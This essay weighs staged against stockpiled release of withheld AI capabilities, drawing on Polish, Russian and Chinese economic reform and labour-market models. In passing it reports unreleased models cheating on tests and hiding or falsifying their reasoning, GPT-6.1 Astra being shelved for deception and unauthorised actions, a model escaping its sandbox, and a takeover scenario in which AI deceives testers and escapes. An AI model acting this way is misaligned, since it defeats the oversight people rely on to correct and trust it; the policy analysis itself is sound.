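# Releasing Withheld AI Capabilities All at Once or in Steps: The Arguments and the Evidence from Post-Soviet and Chinese Reform

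## What it means to withhold an AI capability, and what the economic transitions were

Withholding an AI capability means keeping it from the public after its developer has finished it, though the developer, a government or chosen partners may still use it. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding unknown flaws in an operating system. One model has many capabilities, so a company can block a few of them and sell the rest.

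Companies withhold AI capabilities mainly because they fear misuse or cannot yet trust a model to stay within its instructions. They may also have commercial reasons, since a model that speeds up AI research is very valuable to a company building the next one. In June 2026 the US government also intervened, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to give its GPT-5.6 model first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving each customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

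Someone then has to decide whether to release a withheld capability at all and, if so, whether to release it together with everything else that has been withheld or in steps. Economists argued over a similar choice in the 1990s, when some thirty countries were giving up central planning. Poland and Russia freed most of their prices overnight, while China took well over a decade. There is a long record of what happened to jobs, firms, courts and governments after those reforms, but the AI releases of 2026 are far too recent to have one.

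### Three dates

Every capability has three dates: the day its developer finishes training it, the day the developer starts to use it, and the day the public gets it. These dates can be far apart, as they were for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report on the model, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check of whether it might damage the company's infrastructure. Anthropic decided against general release, but by 7 April some organisations that maintain important software had access through Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity work only.

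On 9 June the public instead got Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it came with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against sensitive questions about biology. So partners waited six weeks after Anthropic's own staff, and the public waited fifteen weeks for a related model with some functions blocked. Fifteen weeks was roughly the whole delay for general programming, but the public still did not have access to the capability for attacking software.

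The first date is the hardest to fix, because companies use early versions before training ends. The second can be reversed. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had given some staff a model built for very long tasks, seen failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. OpenAI now divides its safety work in much the same way. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, OpenAI's term for use by outsiders.

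Between the second date and the third, the developer can do things that nobody outside can. The internal-public gap is the difference in ability between the best capability in use inside a developer and the best available to the public. Its size depends on how fast models improve as well as how long release is delayed, so a three-month delay meant little when models improved slowly but means more when they improve fast.

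### The release options

Suppose a developer finishes one new capability each quarter: A in January, B in April, C in July and D in October. It could release them in any of these ways.

| Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | January | April | July | October |
| Fixed lag of six months | July | October | January of the next year | April of the next year |
| Stockpile and release | January of the next year | January of the next year | January of the next year | January of the next year |
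| Staged release | Partners in January, paying customers in March, everyone in May | Partners in April, paying customers in June, everyone in August | Partners in July, paying customers in September, everyone in November | Partners in October, paying customers in December, everyone in February |

Immediate release makes each capability public as soon as it is ready. A fixed lag delays every capability by the same amount. Under stockpile and release, withheld capabilities accumulate and then become public together. Staged release widens access in steps.

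Under both the fixed lag and the stockpile, a company withholds a finished capability, but the effects on the public differ. Under the lag, people experience the same sequence of changes as they would with immediate release, only six months later, and no single change is larger. Under the stockpile, four changes arrive in one month, and anyone whose job or security depends on several of them has to deal with them all at once. An objection to sudden change therefore applies to the stockpile but barely to the lag. The lag's main drawback is that the public goes without something useful for six months while insiders have it.

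Withholding can also end without a sudden release. A developer can release a stockpile in steps, or a rival can release something equivalent first, leaving little to withhold. The developer can also keep the capability internal for good, a possibility that people in the industry now discuss openly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far stronger than the public ones. They reported a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some doubted that the companies should train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair warning against treating permanent withholding as the cautious default.

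A developer can also partly withhold a capability by releasing what it produces but not the capability itself. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Anyone can use the result, but nobody outside Anthropic can give that model another problem.

### The kinds of step

Staged release covers several practices that have little in common beyond the name, and companies usually mix them.

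The most common way to release a capability in steps is to open it to one group of users before others. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT subscribers, businesses and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay that short leaves time to catch a technical fault, but not for a profession or a regulator to adjust. When access is limited to approved organisations or people, the arrangement is called vetted access, and it can last for months or have no end date.

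A company can also withhold some of a model's functions from people who already have access to the model. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before that launch, that it would open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is the public version, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted security teams and life scientists. Outside those areas, the two versions can perform almost equally well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and the restricted version scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene.

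Price also restricts access, though less visibly. Claude Fable 5 was public from its first day in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed it at $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output. Subscribers needed a professional or enterprise plan. Heavy use therefore went to those who could pay. A price cut widens access much as opening the model to a new group of users would, although companies seldom describe price cuts as release decisions.

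Finally, a company can release in steps by model version, publishing a weak version first and stronger ones later. This is what "staged release" originally meant in AI, starting with GPT-2.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not promise to release the full model. The withholding became the first stage of a sequence only that May, when OpenAI added the term "staged release" in an update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The update defined the term as "the gradual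 release of a family of models over time", meant to give people time to assess each model and its effects before the next was released.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. The February model had 124 million parameters, by OpenAI's later count. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. OpenAI gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions and used their findings. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to publish the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught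 about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the end, but this is limited support for releasing in steps, because GPT-2 might have done no more harm if OpenAI had published all of it in February. GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards, and the final stage added little to what a determined person could already get. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI said it continued the staged release partly to give the field a complete test case. The episode does show that results from one stage can inform the decision on the next.

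OpenAI later called its general policy "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching how people use it, and improving the next one and its safeguards accordingly. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives three reasons for the policy. OpenAI learns about safety and misuse from how systems are used, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits. These reasons rest on the view that powerful AI will arrive as a series of gradually stronger systems, and that developers can learn something from each about the next. If it arrived in one jump instead, they would learn little from earlier systems, and caution would mean holding back. OpenAI said its treatment of GPT-2 reflected the one-jump view, and that it had since moved to the gradual one.

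Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had co-written the May 2019 update, objected. He praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment. The 2019 record supports him, since OpenAI published a version, studied it and then published a larger one, which is the procedure it later recommended. The underlying disagreement between Brundage and OpenAI is over how much evidence of danger a company needs before it slows down.

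OpenAI kept the policy in 2026 but attached more conditions to it. In January, *Release Schedules and Iterative Deployment with Open AI's Ziad Reslan* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026), a podcast with a member of OpenAI's policy staff, still discussed it as the company's approach, and the programme notes described it as controversial at times. In July, after the pause in internal access, OpenAI said the experience had reinforced the case for the policy, and described a cycle that starts with limited, monitored use inside the company. By September it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards. These steps are consistent with *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which OpenAI had written that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms came to outweigh the benefits.

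Keeping the first rounds inside the company limits what the policy can achieve, though. The company can still learn a good deal about a model's misbehaviour from its own staff, but society cannot adapt to a system it has no contact with, and the public cannot use it directly. Two of OpenAI's three reasons therefore depend on the third date, when outsiders get access.

### Planned economies and three reforms

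Under central planning, the state owned nearly all industry. A planning office set each firm's output for the year and assigned it the coal, steel or cloth it needed from other firms. Officials also fixed prices, often for years at a time. Because these prices did not rise when buyers wanted more than sellers had, as market prices do, shortages showed up as queues and empty shelves. A state monopoly handled foreign trade. Firms that lost money seldom closed, because the state covered their losses. Many large firms also supplied their workers with housing, clinics and nurseries.

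Leaving such a system involved several separate changes. Under price liberalisation, officials stopped fixing prices and let buyers and sellers set them. Opening trade allowed firms to import and export without going through the state monopoly. Privatisation moved state firms to private owners by sale, by transfer to managers and workers, or through vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares. In mass privatisation, a large share of state firms changes hands within about two years. Governments also had to write laws on contracts, banks and bankruptcy that had not been needed under planning.

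Big bang reform, often called shock therapy, frees prices, opens trade and starts privatisation at nearly the same time. Gradualism spreads partial steps over years. Partial reform falls between the two: a government has freed some parts of the economy but still controls connected parts.

Poland was the first of the big bang cases. Its parliament passed a package of laws in the last days of 1989, and on 1 January 1990 the government freed most prices, opened foreign trade, made the currency convertible for trade and cut subsidies. The programme became known as the Balcerowicz Plan, after the finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz. Ownership changed more slowly. Shops were privatised early and parliament adopted a general privatisation law in July 1990, but a mass scheme covering some 500 larger firms began only in 1995.

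Russia started two years later, days after the Soviet Union dissolved. On 2 January 1992 the government of President Boris Yeltsin, with Yegor Gaidar in charge of economic policy, freed most prices but kept controls on energy and some staple foods. A decree at the end of that month allowed people and firms to trade freely. In October the state began handing out privatisation vouchers to every citizen, and the programme ran until mid-1994. Russia therefore privatised large firms much faster than Poland did, though both countries' reforms are commonly called "shock therapy".

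China's reform conventionally dates from a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee in December 1978, but the old system did not end on any single day. Farming changed first, as households took over plots from the collectives during the next few years, delivered a quota to the state and kept or sold the rest. In 1980 the government opened four special economic zones on the southern coast to foreign investment. By the mid-1980s industry had a two-track system, with planned prices for quotas and market prices for anything firms produced beyond them. By 1992, when the party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal, markets set most prices. The main restructuring of state firms came later in the 1990s.

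### The claims on each side

People who favour steps, in economic reform or in AI, make three main claims. Workers, courts and regulators can adapt to only so much change in a year, so several small changes do less damage than one large change of the same total size. Each step produces evidence about what goes wrong that planners can use before taking the next. A mistake that reaches a few users or one province is easier to correct than one that reaches everyone.

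Those who favour releasing everything at once answer that connected changes often work only together. For example, a bakery free to set the price of bread gains little if it still has to wait for the state to assign it flour. They also argue that while access is partial, the people who have it can profit at the expense of those who do not, which gives them a reason to block the next step, and that a government or company willing to open up may later change its mind or lose control, so the steps it postpones may never happen.

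## How withholding widens the gap between insiders and the public

The gap between insiders and the public opens when a developer's staff start using a model that outsiders cannot. It widens because the staff go on to build a better model, often with help from the one they have just finished, while the public still has an older one.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains 5 units of capability every month, and its staff and the public start with the same model. The developer could stockpile its gains and release them together every six months, or release each gain six months after making it. The table counts units from the starting point.

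| Months elapsed | Developer | Public under stockpile | Gap | Public under fixed lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 6, just before release | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6, just after release | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 9 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 12, just before release | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 12, just after release | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Each stockpile ends in one jump of 30 units, which closes the gap until the next stockpile builds up. Under the fixed lag, the public gains 5 units a month after the first six months, but insiders stay 30 units ahead for as long as the policy lasts. The lag never gives the public a better model than the stockpile does, and usually gives a worse one. So although the lag avoids sudden change, someone who worries about what insiders might do with a permanent lead should prefer the stockpile.

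If growth doubles to 10 units a month, the same six-month delay produces a jump of 60 or a lead of 60. To keep either figure at 30, the developer would have to cut the delay to three months. Under the lag, the public would also find out about the faster growth six months late. Until then, people would still see monthly steps of 5 while the insiders' lead climbed from 30 to 60.

A withheld model can cause the faster growth if staff use it for research, and keeping it from the public does not slow that research.

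The example is simpler than reality. Capability has no natural unit, a gain of 5 may matter far more in one field than in another, and people are slow to adopt even the capabilities available to them.

### The gap in late 2026

The best evidence on growth inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the measured figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that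 AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. But even at the lower figures, a delay of the same length covers more progress than it used to. The public got Fable 5 fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Fifteen weeks at twice the old pace bring as much progress as thirty weeks used to, and at 1.4 times the old pace they bring as much as twenty-one.

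Outsiders were slow to see the acceleration, much as the fixed-lag example would predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but data on internal models ruled this out. Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of the same report it called a figure above 2 plausible.

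METR's chart scores models on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark results into one number. Using this chart, Jacob Brinton estimates in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one from late February to late September 2026. On Epoch AI's own index, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, so if the two scales are comparable, the average gap was a little over half of that difference. The true lead may have been larger, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and smaller teams may have had it sooner.

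A gap of that size is hard to reconcile with Mills's November reporting, whose sources described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, but they were describing later models than those on METR's chart. They said the companies were struggling to release these models because training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing by cheating. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

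Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed. If the companies did keep their strongest models internal, they could still sell outside customers products for business, science and mathematics. But the lag in the example would then have no end date, and the insiders' lead would grow for as long as research continued.

OpenAI had already cancelled one release by then. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model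 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model's greater persistence made it useful but came with more unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so the public waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by a modest 5.2 points on a benchmark of multi-step professional work and cost less than a third as much to run. Everyday users missed less, because OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) used as the baseline for its successor. Delaying one model by a few weeks had little effect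 on the gap between insiders and the public, and it probably spared users a model that deceived them.

### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes the fullest argument against withholding, and it comes from people who are very worried about AI. The essay appeared in mid-2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might escape human control. It recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

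The argument starts from a simplified account of how an AI could take over. A company first lets its staff use an AI to build a stronger one, which it then releases to the public. If the stronger AI is able and inclined to seize control, it does. Otherwise it helps build the next model, and the cycle repeats. On this account, waiting until the public release to intervene is too late, even though the catastrophe comes after it, because the AI that did the research has already determined its successor's goals. If that AI had bad goals or served only a handful of people, its successor probably will too.

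The author also doubts that anyone could keep the successor unreleased for long. It might pass safety tests by deceiving the testers, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. It might escape, or someone might steal it. Even if none of this happened, competing companies and governments would badly want to use it.

This part of the argument assumes that AI will soon do most AI research and could pass its goals on to the next model. The other part, about how well society prepares, needs neither assumption. People learn what AI can do mostly by using it, so when the gap is large, voters, officials and outside researchers are reacting to models that are already out of date. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress, which is one reason nobody acts in time. A gap also concentrates power in the company and keeps useful tools from outside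 safety researchers. In the author's view, opening a model to selected partners fixes little of this, even if it gives them a commercial advantage.

METR's study supports the argument about preparation, because outsiders misjudged the pace of progress while they could see only public models. But METR corrected the mistake without anyone releasing a model, which weakens the argument. A company can therefore close part of the information gap through inspection and disclosure, even for a model that is too dangerous to sell. In this case, though, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public got METR's conclusion with little of the evidence behind it.

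The essay goes further for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, proposing that companies release them before using them for that research. Others have since turned the idea into proposed rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a legal waiting period, 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a new model to help build its successor. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) liked the idea but proposed that no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Brinton would let companies do research only with models they have released.

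Amodei's version would slow growth inside the company but leave the public as many months behind as before. The other two would make the insiders' main advantage depend on release. Their weakness is that some models are more dangerous in public hands than in a laboratory. A company with a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen would have to release it as it is, remove the dangerous function before releasing it, or give up using it for research.

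### Misuse, rivals and slower development

The most immediate reason to accept a gap is the risk of misuse. *The Deferral Trap*, an article published at the University of Maryland, says Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to let defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had equivalent capabilities. On this view, the gap protects people because a defender who is 30 units ahead of every attacker can find and fix flaws first.

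*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts much of this. It says that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce danger in the short term, though it does not count Mythos among them and tentatively argues that it should have been released soon after training. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because public release shows people what the risks are and brings in more defenders. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but a company can make a model refuse dangerous biology questions without depriving many defenders of help.

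One possible policy is to keep the gap wide permanently, so that defenders always have the largest possible lead. This would be very expensive and take unusual discipline. If it broke down, the public would face the jump in the worked example unprepared. A delay is easiest to justify when defenders have a specific task to finish before the release. For example, a release can wait while software maintainers patch a list of known flaws, but no such list exists for most of what a general-purpose model can do.

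Release also helps rivals, who can use a public model to automate their own research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). Either would bring powerful AI sooner and shrink the leader's advantage. The author thinks this may be the biggest downside of release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Companies can reduce the downside by blocking the use of a public model for advanced AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do. People who trust the leader to be the most careful company will want it to have more time, while those who fear concentrated power won't see a smaller lead as a loss.

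Finally, delaying release may be a first step towards slowing development. The essay's author thinks this "very possible", and asks people who support delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a company can move from delaying releases to slowing development. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

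Release delays do not seem to have caused the August pause, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two internal causes: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. Delaying a release also does not slow development by itself, since METR found in November that Anthropic was speeding up in a year when the company had held back Mythos Preview.

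### Going straight to superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, left to start Safe Superintelligence. He once planned the longest period of withholding of all, a "straight shot" to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker products along the way. If capabilities continued to grow by 5 units a month for five years, the public would go from 0 to 300 units in one step.

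In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said the attraction of the straight shot was that a company with no products can concentrate on research and come out when it is ready. Companies that sell products are in a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. But when asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "maybe". He said building superintelligence might take too long, and he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He called watching an AI do something "incomparable" to reading an essay about it, which is easy to forget.

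Patel also argued that aircraft and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and saw no reason why superhuman AI should be an exception. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release. The system might start out like a very bright fifteen-year-old who knows little and has to learn each job by doing it, so deployment would involve trial and error.

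That reply answers only part of the objection. Steps taken after a straight shot would spread out the public's access, but on the first day of release insiders would still be ahead by everything they had built in secret. Sutskever made a more important concession later in the interview, that over the previous year they had come to put more weight on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". Even people who work on AI struggle to imagine systems much stronger than today's, and Sutskever predicted that once AI felt powerful to them, companies would become far more cautious and governments keener to act. This is the same argument about preparation that AI Futures makes, though Sutskever's company had been founded on the opposite plan. Sutskever said only that the change "may" affect the company's plans.

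### How long a stockpile lasts

All of this assumes that a developer can keep a stockpile to itself, which rivals make difficult. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Suppose rivals in the worked example published open models four months behind the developer. At the end of the six-month stockpile, the public would already have 10 of the 30 units from those rivals, so the jump would be only 20. A longer stockpile would not make the jump any bigger, because the developer would still be only four months ahead.

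The limit is looser in practice. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as fourteen. Both figures measure the lag behind released models. Rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to, so they would probably take longer to match a withheld one. If several leading developers withheld their best models at the same time, the public would wait for the slowest group to catch up.

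Knowledge can also leak without the model. Anthropic said that it redacted the METR report to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that some facts about its methods are valuable to competitors even without the model. Staff also change jobs, and rivals who see a published result learn at least that something is possible.

Theft is the most dangerous way to lose a stockpile. A thief who copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, could run it without the developer's safeguards. If the thief kept quiet, the public and most defenders would still be using the old model, and the attacker would have the head start that the stockpile was meant to give defenders. A longer delay would give thieves more time to steal the model.

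## How fast displaced workers can be absorbed

Releasing a stockpile of AI capabilities could eliminate many jobs within a month. This could be worse than losing the same jobs over several years, depending on how quickly people find other work and whether having many unemployed people at once makes it harder for each of them to find a job. Economists studied this problem in the 1990s, when Central European governments were closing state firms, and some have returned to it because of AI.

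### When unemployment stops private hiring

Aghion and Blanchard (1994), in *On the Speed of Transition in Central Europe*, divided the labour force into state workers, private workers and the unemployed. Private workers produce more than state workers, so an economy that moves people into private firms ends up richer. But new private firms could seldom borrow and had to expand out of profits. The number of people they hire in each period is therefore

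H = a(y − z − w)

where y is what a private worker produces, w is the wage, z is the tax per worker, and a measures how much hiring a given profit brings about. The wage is

w = b + c(r + H/U)

where b is unemployment benefit, r is the interest rate, U is the unemployment rate, and c is how much better off than the unemployed workers must be before they have a reason to work hard. H/U is an unemployed person's chance of finding a job in that period. When the chance is low, firms can pay less, which leaves them more profit and lets them hire more. Up to a point, then, unemployment corrects itself.

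Taxes have the opposite effect. People in work pay for the benefits of people out of work, so Ub = (1 − U)z. At 10% unemployment, each worker pays a ninth of one person's benefit. At 20% each pays a quarter, and at 50% each worker supports one unemployed person. Combining the three equations gives

H = a × U/(U + ca) × [y − rc − b/(1 − U)]

As unemployment rises from zero, the fraction U/(U + ca) grows quickly and hiring increases. At higher unemployment, the last term, b/(1 − U), dominates because it contains the tax, and hiring falls, eventually to zero.

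The peak of this curve limits how fast restructuring can proceed. If restructuring puts people out of work faster than private firms can ever hire them, unemployment rises past the peak, taxes reduce profits, and hiring falls as more people need jobs. Eventually the private firms close. This can happen even if every restructured firm produces more than it did before.

Even if job losses stay under the speed limit, an economy can fail to absorb displaced workers when unemployment starts too high. Releasing a stockpile of withheld AI capabilities is closer to this case, because the job losses would come in one initial jump.

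Firms that expect the reform to fail will not invest, and the lack of investment can make it fail. Aghion and Blanchard suggested that a government could prevent this by announcing that it would suspend restructuring if unemployment passed a set level. A credible promise to slow down would make the reform more likely to be completed. An AI developer releasing in steps could publish a similar rule, but one that had released its stockpile all at once would have little left to pause.

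In a second version of the model, workers in state firms decide whether to restructure, as Polish workers could in practice. High unemployment makes them refuse, so a government that pushes too hard at the start may end up with slower restructuring. Aghion and Blanchard thought this described Poland, where only 2.3% of unemployed people found work each month in 1992, compared with about 25% in the United States. They thought Bulgaria, where the figure was 1.1%, might be near the point of collapse.

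The case for waiting depends on old firms being able to survive without restructuring, as many Chinese state firms did until the layoffs of the late 1990s. Aghion and Blanchard conceded that if old firms shrink anyway, going too slowly can also derail the transition.

The economist Patrick Kehoe, commenting on Aghion and Blanchard's paper, argued that a much simpler model could explain most of its story, one in which output falls at first because people produce nothing while they look for new jobs. He also noted that their model predicts rising productivity, whereas productivity in Polish state industry had fallen. If unemployment benefits cause the trouble, he added, the model could be read as a case for abolishing them, though he doubted that Aghion and Blanchard meant that. They had described the tax as a stand-in for several costs of unemployment, including early pensions, cuts in public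 investment and investors' fear of a political reversal, and abolishing benefits would leave those costs in place.

Unemployment benefit is the only transfer to losers in the model, and its level is assumed to be fixed. *The Optimal Speed of Transition* finds a speed limit even without labour-market frictions, because closing state firms too fast can reduce incomes enough to slow private growth, especially early on.

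### One shock or four

A simpler example separates the effect of timing from the effect of taxes. Suppose an AI release displaces 1,200 people in a region where employers can take on 100 of them a month. The developer could release everything at once, or in four equal steps three months apart. The table shows how many people are waiting for work each month, counted just after any release that month.

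| Month | One release | Four releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 3 | 900 | 300 |
| 6 | 600 | 300 |
| 9 | 300 | 300 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The last person finds work twelve months after the start either way, but the average time out of work is six months after the single release and only six weeks with the steps. In total, the 1,200 people spend 7,200 months out of work in the first case and 1,800 in the second. With the steps, they spend the other 5,400 months in their old jobs, and nobody starts a new job later as a result, because employers fill 100 vacancies a month throughout. The technology's users, however, wait four and a half months longer on average for what it can do.

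The advantage of steps is much smaller if employers hire a fixed share of the people waiting instead of a fixed number. Each person's chances then don't depend on how many others are looking, so the average wait is the same under both plans and steps can only lower the peak. At the Czech Republic's 1992 rate, when 18% of unemployed people found work each month, the four steps would lower the peak from 1,200 people waiting to about 610. At Poland's rate of 2.3%, the peak would still be about 1,080, because people would wait more than three years on average and steps three months apart would have nearly the same effect as one shock.

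Releasing capabilities in steps helps most when displaced workers have to queue, for instance for a limited number of training places, and when the gaps between steps are long enough for the queue to clear. Real labour markets probably fall between the two cases, but they could be worse than both if the backlog itself reduces hiring. The taxes in Aghion and Blanchard's model are one way this could happen. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models another, in which displaced workers spend less, other firms lose sales, and those firms automate faster to cut costs. New kinds of work and transfers that keep up people's spending can offset this spiral, but without them it can become explosive if AI improves quickly enough. Chen calls the exercise a stress test and makes no forecast.

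### When slower automation helps

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) studies displaced workers who have few chances to change jobs and little access to credit. Both conditions matter because slow re-employment alone does not prove that firms automate too fast. Workers with savings or access to loans could support themselves while retraining. For workers without them, automation reduces income now, when they need it most, and much of the benefit comes later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate.

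When displaced workers cannot borrow enough, automation goes too far too soon, even by the standards of a government that cares only about efficiency and not about helping the poor. Beraja and Zorzi estimated that the best policy would slow automation considerably and raise welfare by 4%. Their argument assumes that the government can tax automation but cannot redistribute enough to make up for workers' lack of credit. Generous social insurance does not remove the case for slowing automation, but completely solving the borrowing problem would.

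In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) asked how large a temporary tax on using a new technology should be. In their model, the technology can replace workers in some jobs and becomes cheaper over time. As its cost falls, so do wages in those jobs, and workers leave at a steady rate for jobs that the technology does not affect. The tax keeps wages higher for those who have not yet left.

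For each kind of job, the tax formula multiplies three numbers: total wages relative to spending on the technology, the extra value of a dollar to those workers compared with the average person, and the percentage fall in their wage when use of the technology rises by 1%. The tax rate is the sum of these products over all jobs. It is highest when many people are stuck in the affected jobs and have lost a lot of income, and it falls to zero once they have all left.

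Lehr and Restrepo estimated that only 2.7% of workers a year moved out of American routine jobs affected by automation, and 1.8% a year out of work exposed to Chinese imports. For routine jobs, this slow exit justified a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, phased out gradually afterwards. They also studied Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. Under the best policy, tariffs in 2000 would still have been a quarter of their original level. The actual speed would have been justified only if workers had changed jobs at a rate of 20% a year, but the estimated rate was 3%.

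At these rates, the AI delays of 2026 are very short compared with the time workers need to change occupation. If 2.7% of affected workers move each year, little more than 1% would move during a six-month delay, and fewer than a quarter would have moved after a decade. A delay can be long enough for patching software and still do almost nothing for these workers.

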